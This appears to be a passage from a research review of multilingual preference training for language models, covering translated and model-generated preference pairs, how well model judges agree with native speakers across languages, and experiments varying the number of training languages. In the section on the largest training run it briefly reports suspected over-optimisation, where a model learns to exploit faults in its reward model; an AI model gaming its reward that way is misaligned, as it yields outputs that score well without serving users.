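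Dang and colleagues' pairs usually train a model to avoid translated text, while Yang and colleagues' pairs train it to produce more. Both can help, because the better answers in Dang's pairs came from a multilingual model and those in Yang's came from an English-centred model answering in English. The imbalance rule weakens as a model improves in other languages, so Yang and colleagues expect the gains to level off. They also describe the signal as coarse. If a model gave more accurate information about Brazilian identity cards when asked in Portuguese, the rule would still mark its Portuguese answer as worse.

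### Implicit cross-lingual rewarding

The same group's next method, described in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), scores each response individually, using the reward implicit in DPO. A model trained with DPO on English preference pairs differs from its reference model, the version before that training, only in what it learned from those pairs. If the training made a response much more probable, the English preferences favour that response.

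The score for a response is:

score = β × log(P_trained / P_reference) − α × length

P_trained and P_reference are the probabilities of the response under the two models, β is a constant, and α sets the length penalty. Both models receive the prompt in English, with an added instruction to answer in the target language.

Suppose β is 0.1 and one French response has a log-probability of −180 under the trained model and −200 under the reference model. Its score before the length penalty is 0.1 × 20, or 2. A second response has log-probabilities of −150 and −155, so its score is 0.5. The second response is more probable under both models, but the first scores higher because English preference training raised its probability more.

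The full pipeline is:

1. Google Translate puts 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French.
2. The English-aligned model writes ten responses to each prompt in each language.
3. The formula scores every response against the English version of its prompt.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. The researchers set α separately for each language so that preferred and rejected responses have similar average lengths.
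5. The model trains on the pairs, and the process repeats.

No response needs translating. Yang and colleagues tested two alternatives, one that kept the prompt in its own language and one that translated the response into English before scoring. They had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs per language and trained a model for one round with each method. Averages for the four languages other than English are:

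| Scoring method | Labels that GPT-4o agreed with | Length-controlled win rate after one round |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original response | 65% | 15.5% |
| Original prompt, original response | 56% | 12.5% |
| English prompt, response translated into English | 47% | 7.3% |

The starting model's win rate was 11.0%, so translating the responses made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation distorts the meaning. The formula is also unusually sensitive to wording because it uses the probability of an exact text, so after translation its score depends as much on the translator's phrasing as on the original answer.

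This shows that translating into English to use a model's stronger language can lose more than it gains. Okapi's rankings may not have been equally bad, because ChatGPT did the translations there, whereas here the language model translated its own responses. ChatGPT also compared four texts directly instead of calculating probabilities.

Two rounds with the original responses raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across all five languages from 13.7% to 26.4%. Responses became about a third longer, which tends to raise scores from model judges. After correction for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. The earlier imbalance method reached 13.9% from the same starting model. Most of the benefit came from relatively few prompts. With 1,000 per language, the corrected rate rose to 15.9% after one round, and with 5,000 it rose to 17.7%.

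In a separate experiment with lower-resource languages, the corrected win rate rose from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai and from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili. The method can only choose among responses that the model already writes, so if all ten Swahili responses are poor, even the best is not a good example.

The scores also carry English preferences into the other languages. The starting model learned these preferences from UltraFeedback, a large English dataset of judgements made by AI rather than directly by people. And because the formula uses the English prompt, the scores can't reflect distinctions that English lacks. A French user may address the chatbot as *tu* or *vous*, but the English prompt has only "you", which doesn't show which form the reply should use. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

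### CroCo

A newer method combines a model's own responses with a separate reward model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, worked at the University of Copenhagen and are not the group behind Community Alignment. They tested whether a reward model that had learned only from English preferences could label data in other languages:

1. TranslateGemma-27B translates 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
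2. The model to be trained writes 64 responses to each prompt in each language, or 1.28 million responses per language.
3. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores them. Its preference data was in English, but the language model underneath is multilingual.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one. The rejected response is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average.
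5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, either in one language at a time or in all seven together.

If the scores for a prompt average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the target for the rejected response is 4. Earlier work in English found that choosing the response closest to this target worked better than always taking the lowest score. The two rules will often pick similar responses, though, because only one or two of the 64 responses will fall below the target if the scores follow a bell curve.

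In the multilingual version, the preferred and rejected responses can be in different languages. This raises the question of which language the prompt should be in. Zhang and colleagues tried three options with EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and measured the change in its average score on a set of language and knowledge tests:

| Language | Prompt matches preferred response | Prompt language random | Prompt matches rejected response |
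|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Matching the preferred response's language to the prompt's worked best in every language except Italian. The likely reason is that if a Danish prompt comes with a preferred response in French and a rejected one in Danish, training makes the model more likely to answer Danish prompts in French. The Italian results went strongly the other way, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of Italian tests and the variation among them.

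Even with the right prompt language, a model can get a mixed pair right by checking the language and ignoring the content if only the preferred response is in the user's language. Mixed pairs also require scores to be comparable across languages. For EuroLLM-9B, the reward model's average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a typical spread of about 6 within a language. This small difference is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the reward model ranks Danish responses correctly.

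The gains were clearer in open-ended writing than on the tests. Across all seven languages, the trained EuroLLM-9B had length-controlled win rates against the original model of 54% to 58% with one model as judge and 51% to 57% with another. Tiny Aya 3B, a smaller model, improved in every language under the first judge, but under the second, the trained version scored below the original in English and Danish.

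Zhang and colleagues argue that a model must learn from its own responses. Training EuroLLM-9B on responses by Tiny Aya 3B raised its test scores by an average of about 0.2 points across the seven languages, compared with 0.4 when it was trained on its own responses. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the smaller model may also have written worse responses. If they are right, developers would need to generate new data for each model, whereas they can at least reuse the prompts and judgements in a human dataset.

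### Cost, translation and native speakers

The five methods use models very differently:

| Method | Source of the verdict | Translated responses | Prompts per language | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi | ChatGPT's ranking | All, before ranking | 42,000 | 4 |
| Dang and colleagues | Reward model | One in each pair | Up to 10,000 | 2 |
| Language imbalance | Fixed rule | One in each pair | 1,000 | 2 |
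| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | Change in probability after English DPO | None | 3,000 | 10 |
| CroCo | Reward model trained on English preferences | None | 20,000 | 64 |

The imbalance method is the cheapest way to produce labels because it needs no scoring. Implicit rewarding needs more responses, but its scores come from two models that the developer already has. Okapi needed more than a million ranking conversations with ChatGPT, as well as about four million translated instructions. CroCo's experiments took around 8,000 GPU hours, including the comparisons between methods. At one dollar per hour, that would cost around $8,000, roughly what Pariksha's workers earned for 65,070 judgements. Model-generated data isn't always cheaper than human data, but the same computing budget can cover languages for which raters are hard to find.

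All five methods translate their prompts from English, so even those that don't translate responses use questions that English speakers thought of. Translating prompts may not always be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues compared training EuroLLM-9B on English pairs alone with training it on pairs in the target language. The target-language pairs gave better test scores in four of six languages, but a large gain in Italian dominated the average. Without Italian, the English pairs gave a slightly larger average gain, 0.6 points against 0.3.

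None of the five papers describes native speakers checking the preference pairs. Dang and colleagues used test prompts that professional annotators had corrected in five languages, but a model judged the answers. The other projects also relied on model judges or translated tests. A model that generates, labels and grades text according to similar preferences could improve on all these measures and still write Bengali that sounds odd to a Bengali speaker.

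Before training on several thousand model-labeled pairs in a language, a developer could afford to have three native speakers each judge the same 200 of them. This would cost about 72 dollars at Pariksha's rate, or 900 dollars at SEA-Guard's. It would estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often the model's labels match the speakers' majority judgment. That is precise enough to distinguish labels that are right 80% of the time from coin flips.

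## How well model judges work across languages

A developer who uses a model to label Kannada pairs needs to know how often Kannada speakers would agree with its labels. Researchers test this in two ways. The cheaper way is to translate the prompts and responses of an English benchmark and keep the English labels. This mostly measures whether the model reaches the same verdict when the language changes. The other way is to ask native speakers to judge responses in their own language and compare their verdicts with the model's. This is needed to find out whether the model detects problems that native speakers notice, such as an odd phrase or a government office that doesn't exist in their country.

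### A translated benchmark

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) starts from RewardBench, an English test of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers used Google Translate to translate it into 23 languages, apparently counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. People then checked the translations, and the researchers removed items that had several errors or made sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed coding tasks that translated badly. This left 2,869 items per language.

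The translations were not the work of professional translators, though at least one later paper describes them that way. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether human-written translations would change the results.

A judge scores a point when it prefers the response that RewardBench marks as better, so guessing would give about 50%. The test covers prompted model judges, ordinary reward models, and models trained with DPO, whose probabilities serve as scores. Prompted judges lost about 3 points on average between English and the other languages, while the other two types lost more than 8. The judges also differed in how much their accuracy varied by language:

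| Judge | Type | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-trained | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Reward model | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |

The Tülu reward model is useful in Portuguese but performs close to chance in Hindi, a difference that its average across languages doesn't show.

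The ten best judges lost the least on reasoning items, an average of 2.3 points, probably because code and equations look much the same in any language. They lost an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat, and two of them lost more than 20.

Some of the drop in scores outside English comes from the translations rather than the judges. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model, scores dropped by a further 1 to 3 points. For prompted judges, this further drop is as large as most of the gap between English and the other languages, so better translations might close part of that gap.

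### Checking the labels with native speakers

An English label can stop being right after translation. To check, Gureja and colleagues showed native speakers a sample of items in three languages and asked which response they preferred. They measured agreement with the English labels before and after cleaning up the data:

| Language | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
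| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Most disagreements concerned safety prompts, where the native speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors, talked to the annotators and updated the labels to reflect what the safety items were meant to test. The later figures use the updated labels, so the first column better shows how often a native speaker agrees without being told the policy.

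Such a policy can be debatable. In one Indonesian item, a user with anxiety asks about preparing valerian root or kava, and one response refuses while the other gives general guidance. Many people would prefer the guidance, in Indonesian or in English. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 83% and 85% in these three languages, about the same as the native speakers' first-round agreement. A judge that loses points on M-RewardBench may therefore simply share the annotators' view of refusals.

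A smaller part of the benchmark uses human translators' ratings instead of reusing English labels. It contains pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese. When one translation was clearly better, GPT-4o chose correctly 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the direction. When the two were closer in quality, its accuracy was 61% for English into German and 80% for English into Chinese. These figures are rough, with 100 pairs per direction, but they suggest that judges are less accurate on fine differences in wording than the overall scores indicate.

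### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

M-RewardBench measures only whether a judge picks the better of two responses. Many pipelines also use the judge's scores directly, for example to discard responses below a cut-off. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether equivalent responses get equal scores in different languages.

They took 400 rejected responses from RewardBench and their M-RewardBench translations, and had four prompted judges and four reward models score each one. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardised their scores. The averages for some of the 23 languages were:

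| Language | Prompted judges, grade from 1 to 5 | Reward models, standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81. This may be surprising, since models are usually worse at writing and understanding languages with less web text.

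Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated, but it was machine translated. The error matters because their comparison relies on the content being equivalent across languages. Only the English responses are originals. Machine translation may have removed some of the faults that got those responses rejected, which could help explain why English came last with the reward models. It doesn't easily explain why Hindi scores higher than Italian, as both are translations. The prompted judges also received their instructions in the language of the response, so differences between the translated instructions could have affected their grades. The reward models received no instructions, but their scores also varied by language.

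The researchers suspect that judges are more lenient when they are less certain. Across languages, the reward models gave higher scores where the underlying language model assigned the text a lower probability. Within a single language the pattern was inconsistent, and for chat prompts three of the four reward models tended to give less probable responses lower scores. Uncertainty may contribute to the language effect, but it leaves much of it unexplained.

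Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency. The gap between the languages they scored most generously and most strictly ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points on the five-point scale.

### What a constant shift does and doesn't affect

Suppose a reward model gives a good Italian answer a score of 1 and a bad one −1, and adds 1.5 to everything in Hindi. A developer keeps every answer that scores above 0:

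| Language | Good answer | Bad answer | Difference | Predicted preference for the good answer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 88% | Good answer only |
| Hindi | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% | Both |

The extra 1.5 cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the judge picks the same winner in both languages. The offset therefore doesn't affect DPO pairs within one language, or RLOO as long as all the responses to a prompt are in the same language.

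The shift causes problems when scores from several languages are pooled. The bad Hindi answer passes the cut-off, and a developer who kept the best-scoring half of a mixed collection would end up with too much Hindi. In a pair that mixes languages, a mediocre Hindi answer that deserves 0 would get 1.5 and beat the good Italian one. If a model can choose which language to reply in, online training could reward it for switching to Hindi. Average scores would also be a poor guide to which languages most need better data, since the shift can hide weak answers.

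Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by setting each reward model's cut-off at its median score across all languages. The share of responses above the cut-off differed by an average of 33 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages. For one reward model, 23% of the rejected English responses to safety prompts scored above the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. On a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the model ranked the better response first in both languages, but the worse response fell below the cut-off in English and above it in Ukrainian.

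The paper argues that ordinary accuracy tests miss the shifted scale because accuracy is uniformly high, but its own results are less uniform. One reward model chose the better chat response 97% of the time in English but only 56% in Hebrew, so some judges have both an accuracy problem and a shifted scale.

The simplest remedy is to subtract from each score the difference between that language's average and the overall average. This reduced the average gap in acceptance from 33 points to 12. It can't remove the whole gap, because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others and translation raises or lowers some responses' scores more than others.

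A correction for a judge's language bias has to be calculated from equivalent content in every language. If a developer calculated it from ordinary chatbot traffic and the Swahili responses really were worse, subtracting their lower average score would hide the difference in quality.

Using a separate cut-off for each language also requires knowing what language a response is in. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, and an off-the-shelf language detector labelled 44% of the mixtures as English. Those items were judged against the lower English cut-off, so 75% of the mixed items passed instead of the intended 50%.

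### Judges that change places

Changing the language can also shift judges' scores by different amounts, so which judge is stricter can depend on the language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models grade the same software, which AI agents had written for 55 tasks, using judging prompts in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o gave an average grade 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11 points lower in Spanish. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge with the higher average changed between languages.

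The study ranks judges by the average score they gave to the same software, so the top-ranked judge is the most lenient but not necessarily the most accurate.

Mahmood and colleagues correct the scores by double-centring, a standard operation in the analysis of variance. For each judge and language, the correction is:

correction = judge's average in that language − judge's average over all languages − all judges' average in that language + overall average

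In an invented example, two judges grade the same responses in three languages:

| | English | Hindi | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge B | 60 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Average | 70 | 68 | 63 | 67 |

Judge A is more generous in English and Hindi, and Judge B in Swahili. For Judge A in English, the correction is 80 − 70 − 70 + 67 = 7, so 7 points come off every score it awards in English. Its corrections for Hindi and Swahili are −1 and −6, and Judge B's are the same numbers with the opposite signs. After subtraction, the averages are:

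| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| Judge B | 67 | 65 | 60 |

After the corrections, Judge A is 6 points more generous in every language. The arithmetic guarantees this for the data used to estimate the corrections, whatever the judges are like, so testing them on new tasks is more informative. Mahmood and colleagues measured how similar the ranking of judges was between languages, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On new tasks, the corrections raised similarity from 0.65 to 0.90. The judges' tendencies in each language are therefore fairly stable, at least for this kind of software task.

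The language averages in the example are still 70 for English and 63 for Swahili, because double-centring removes only effects specific to one judge in one language. If every judge is too generous in Hindi, as the July study suggests, the method doesn't correct the error. It can also remove a real difference between judges. Judge A's English scores might deserve more trust because it is better at English, and the method can't separate that from a bias.

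The corrections use no human labels, so they were also checked against M-RewardBench. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded responses in seven languages. On 700 chat items, the average of the five judges favoured the response labelled as better 68.7% of the time before correction and 76.6% after it.

The improvement is puzzling because the five corrections add up to zero in each language, as Judge A's and Judge B's do above, so subtracting them can't change the five judges' average. Ties may be involved, since the study counts a tie as disagreement and tiny rounding errors could turn exact ties into wins, but Mahmood and colleagues don't discuss this. Until someone explains the gain, it is weak evidence that the correction makes judges agree more with people.

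The 68.7% also does not show that these judges are worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. These judges graded each response separately from 1 to 5, which produces many ties, and the sample was different.

### GPT-4 and Indian raters

Pariksha provides a test with fresh judgements. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons as Karya's workers, and Watts and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. GPT-4 also graded single responses for accuracy, task quality and language, as the workers did:

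| | Workers with one another | Workers with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, all prompts | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Comparisons, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons, local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Single responses, all prompts | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Single responses, local culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 appears to judge almost as well as another human annotator when comparing responses about health and finance. The gap between GPT-4 and human annotators is wider for comparisons about local culture, and much wider when rating responses one at a time.

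Even the small gaps probably understate how much worse GPT-4 is than a single worker. The first column compares individual workers with each other, but the second compares GPT-4 with the workers' combined verdict, which is less noisy. If each worker is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, two workers agree on 68% of pairs, while one worker agrees with the majority of three others on 74%. A judge as good as one worker should therefore have scored above 0.54, but GPT-4 scored slightly below it.

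Agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with the workers at least as well as they agreed with one another.

Watts and colleagues examined where GPT-4's judgments differed from those of human workers. When workers had marked both responses as containing made-up information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. GPT-4 missed grammatical mistakes in the Indian languages and could accept false claims that were stated confidently. It also ranked its own answers an average of 1.4 positions higher than people did. In a preference dataset, such verdicts would label one bad response as good, without showing that people had rejected both.

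GPT-4 agreed with the workers more on the ranking of whole models than on individual comparisons, because many errors average out over thousands of comparisons. The rank correlation between its ranking and theirs was 0.76 on average and 0.82 in Marathi, despite the poor agreement on individual Marathi comparisons. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between two Marathi models but still produce poor Marathi preference pairs.

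### Seeing both responses at once

Whitehouse and colleagues held back 1,766 of MENLO's pairs to test model judges. The judges graded responses from 1 to 5, as the native speakers had. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which its grades implied the same preference, or the same tie, as the human ones:

| Judge | One response at a time | With three graded examples | Both responses together |
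|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |

Showing a judge both responses helped far more than giving it graded examples. It also helped more than the detailed rubrics, which added about 2.5 points when the judge saw one response and 1 point when it saw two. This is probably because a judge that grades responses separately gives many of them the same grade, missing differences that show up when it compares them. In Pariksha, GPT-4's judgments were likewise much closer to people's on comparisons than on single responses.

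A small model that was shown both responses together outperformed every larger model that was shown them separately. Showing the judge both responses together is therefore a cheap improvement for a project with little money.

### Training a judge on native speakers' grades

Even the best of these judges was wrong on about four pairs in ten. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore trained two models on the remaining pairs with GRPO, the group-comparison method related to RLOO. The judge reasons about a pair and then grades both responses. For each grade, it earns 1 point for matching the human grade exactly and half a point for being one off. It earns another point for ranking the responses correctly, including ties. It loses a point for missing grades and 0.2 for formatting mistakes.

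If people gave the responses 4 and 2, a judge that answers 4 and 3 gets 2.5 points: 1 for the exact grade, 0.5 for the near miss and 1 for the right order. A judge that answers 3 and 3 gets only 1 point, for two near misses, because it missed the preference. Adding half points for near misses without the bonus for the right order lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 58.3% to 51.5%, perhaps because the judge learned to give safe, middling grades.

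Training with the full reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 57.1% to 60.0% and that of Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, from 56.3% to 62.6%. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the human grades, without any reasoning, made it worse. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the trained Llama judge as on a par with human annotators, though its choice of the better response still differs from the human label on more than a third of pairs.

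The judges did worst on localised factuality, where training barely helped and sometimes hurt. Rewarding a judge for matching grades can't teach it which documents a Brazilian office asks for, so it probably needs a search tool for such questions.

The trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy ranged from 82.1% in Turkish to 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali, but each language variety has only about 38 test pairs on average. If the true accuracy were 60% everywhere, chance alone would typically spread 47 such results from about 42% to 78%. The Bengali result is a reason to test more Bengali pairs, but it doesn't prove that the judge fails there. The same caution applies to European Spanish, where accuracy appeared to drop 15 points after training, or about six pairs.

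Training on English pairs alone made the judge worse across the 47 varieties. This is a reason not to assume that English judgements will transfer, but some of the decline could come from having so little data. An English-only training set drawn from MENLO would contain roughly 400 pairs, less than a tenth of the full set.

### When people check the result

A judge's mistakes matter most when another model trains on its scores. Whitehouse and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model to improve an ordinary Qwen3-4B. The ordinary model wrote eight responses to each of 3,000 prompts, and the judge graded them in pairs. The researchers left out localised factuality because the judge was too unreliable on it.

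Native speakers of ten higher-resource languages and varieties then compared the new model with the original. The trained Llama judge, which had played no part in the training, did the same:

| | Native speakers | Trained Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| New model better | 55.7% | 69.7% |
| Original better | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Tie | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| Gain in average grade | 0.36 | 0.86 |

People preferred the new model more often than the original, so the improvement was real. But they preferred the original on more than a third of prompts, while the judge preferred it on fewer than a tenth. Anyone relying on the judge would have thought that the training almost never made a response worse.

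Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that model judges favor an exaggerated version of native style. An answer full of local idioms could score well with a judge but irritate a native speaker. The two judges also learned from the same human grades under the same reward, so they may make the same errors, and a model trained to score well with one would then also score well with the other. The untrained GPT-4.1 preferred the new model even more often, on 77.9% of prompts across all 47 varieties, though no people checked most of those.

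The people in this test spoke languages such as French, Hindi and Vietnamese. The gap could well be larger in some other language varieties, but nobody has measured it there.

### mR3 and newer judges

Anugraha and colleagues trained judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The examples combine human preferences with knowledge questions, mathematics, code and safety labels. The judges can grade one response, compare two or answer yes or no, and they explain their verdicts. The researchers report that their 14-billion-parameter judge does better on multilingual benchmarks than GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that generated the explanations used to train it.

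In the mR3 experiments, judges did best with English instructions and English reasoning, whatever the language of the responses. Reasoning in the response's own language did worse, but training narrowed the gap, which matters if a native speaker is going to check the explanation. Twenty annotators in 12 languages often preferred mR3's explanations to those of other reward models, even in some languages absent from its training data, though a convincing explanation can still support the wrong verdict.

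To train mR3, the researchers dropped examples that a smaller model found easy and kept only examples that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly. The second filter removes many faulty labels, but it probably limits what mR3 can learn from native speakers. It also removes every case in which people saw something the large model missed, and a project needs human judgements most in those cases.

Anugraha and colleagues also report their starting models' scores on several benchmarks, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of test. Before any mR3 training, Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% on the English RewardBench and 84.5% on M-RewardBench, but 68.8% on IndoPref, where the labels come from Indonesian speakers' own ratings. Language can't account for the whole drop, because RewardBench mostly pairs a sound response with a clearly faulty one, while IndoPref often pairs two decent responses that differ in appeal.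 Real preference data looks more like IndoPref, so 68.8% is the safer figure for a developer planning to label Indonesian pairs with this model.

The evidence on more recent models comes almost entirely from translated benchmarks. The newest judges in any of these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from the August study, and newer versions have already replaced them. Recent models may well agree with native speakers more often than GPT-4 did in Pariksha, but no published test seems to have compared them with newly collected human judgements in many languages.

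## Training experiments on the number of languages

Because of cross-lingual transfer, a developer may not need preference data in every language. To find out how many languages are worth including, researchers train the same model several times and change only the mix of languages. Dang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in 2024. They used Aya 23 8B, which is now an old model, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a much larger one.

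### One model, four mixtures

Dang and colleagues started with Aya 23 8B, which had been trained on example answers in 23 languages but not on preferences. They trained it on four mixtures of preference data, using DPO and RLOO separately on each. Three of the mixtures have 50,000 prompts each, one in English only, one in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) and one in all 23. The fourth has 230,000 prompts, also in all 23 languages.

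GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, and could call a tie. The averages over all 23 languages were:

| Training mixture | Prompts per language | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| Five languages | 10,000 | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages | About 2,200 | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
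| 23 languages, more data | 10,000 | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

Because some comparisons ended in ties, a win rate under 50% can still be a gain. After DPO on English alone, the trained model won 43.3% of comparisons against the original, lost 40.6% and tied 16.1%. With that many ties, a model no better than the original would have won about 42%. All eight trained models won more often than they lost.

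RLOO improved sharply as the number of languages rose from one to five, then levelled off. DPO improved little over that range and more between five and 23 languages.

Each new language added preference pairs to DPO training but only prompts to RLOO training, and the same Cohere reward model scored the answers in every RLOO run. The RLOO results therefore show the effect of training a model on prompts in more languages, but not whether a reward model needs preference judgements in more languages.

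For DPO, adding languages also added a different type of pair, because pairs in other languages compare a translated answer with a direct one, while the English pairs contain no translations. Some of DPO's gain could come from the contrast between translated and direct answers.

### Summaries and the largest run

The picture was different when the models summarised articles in 15 languages:

| Training mixture | DPO wins | RLOO wins |
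|---|---|---|
| English only | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Five languages | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| 23 languages | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| 23 languages, more data | 56.7% | 68.9% |

Training with RLOO on 23 languages instead of five raised the score on summaries by 5.6 points but made no difference in the main test. Length doesn't seem to explain RLOO's high scores. The original model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO model's 171 and the best DPO model's 234, yet the DPO summaries won less often than the RLOO ones.

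The performance of the largest RLOO run declined after half an epoch (half a pass through its data), so its reported results are from that point. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit faults in the reward model. They suggest that training on more languages and prompts exposes more of these faults.

The length of training may be a simpler explanation. The largest run began to decline after half an epoch of its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs stopped slightly earlier, after two epochs of 50,000 prompts, or 100,000 in total. The five-language run might have declined too if it had continued.

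### Transfer to languages outside the mixture

When trained with RLOO on English prompts alone, the model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. When trained with RLOO on prompts in five languages, it won 54.9% in the other 18 languages and lost 35.5%. The corresponding win rates with DPO were 42.9% and 43.3%.

The RLOO figures imply a win rate of about 52.6% in the five training languages, slightly below the 54.9% in the 18 languages left out of training. In the largest run, which used 10,000 prompts in each of those 18 languages, their average was 53.0%. Training in a particular language therefore brought no visible extra benefit under RLOO. The model probably learned general habits, such as giving fuller answers, that carried over to every language it already knew.

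DPO was more sensitive to the languages in the mixture. The 18 languages averaged 43.3% when they had no preference pairs and 49.7% when each had 10,000, though the second run also had far more data overall.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that aligning models in a few languages also improved their performance in others. After alignment, the models relied more on neurons that several languages share and less on neurons specific to one. The shared neurons may cause this transfer, but that is still a hypothesis.

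### What happened to English

English lost ground under DPO when its share of a fixed budget shrank:

| Training mixture | English prompts | DPO wins | DPO wins minus losses | RLOO wins | RLOO wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 52.0% | 18.5 | 47.5% | 9.0 |
| Five languages | 10,000 | 50.5% | 22.0 | 55.5% | 25.0 |
| 23 languages | About 2,200 | 44.5% | 8.0 | 53.0% | 16.0 |
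| 23 languages, more data | 10,000 | 57.5% | 26.5 | 53.0% | 18.0 |

Dang and colleagues attribute the fall in English performance to negative interference between languages, but a shortage of English pairs fits the results better. English performance was poor only when there were about 2,200 English pairs. It was best in the largest DPO run, which had about 220,000 pairs in other languages and so should have shown the most interference.

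### How small a difference can count

The test had 200 prompts per language, so each language's win rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The margin is larger for the difference between two runs, so even the drop in DPO's English win rate from 52.0% to 44.5% could be due to chance.

Averages over 23 languages are more precise, but by less than expected from the number of comparisons, because the prompts are translations of one English set and a model that mishandles a question in Greek may well mishandle it in Hindi. The margin of error for the difference between two averages would be about two points if the languages were independent, and could be as much as ten if they all behaved alike. RLOO's eight-point rise from one language to five is probably real, but its scores of 54.4%, 54.0% and 53.4% are too close to rank.

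Dang and colleagues also tried only one set of five languages. All five use the Latin alphabet, although the paper describes the set as covering a range of scripts. A set with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese might have transferred better or worse. They also don't report repeat runs, which would show how much results vary by chance. A single run could take five days on eight H100 processors, so repeats would have needed a lot of compute.

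GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge, and nobody checked its choices with speakers of the languages. It agreed with the reward model on most pairs, which may have helped RLOO, since RLOO trains directly on the reward model's scores.

### Reward models trained in another language

Other experiments change the language of the judgements. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on people's ratings of summaries in six languages, then used each reward model to improve summaries in all six. In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, a language model writes 64 summaries of a text and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

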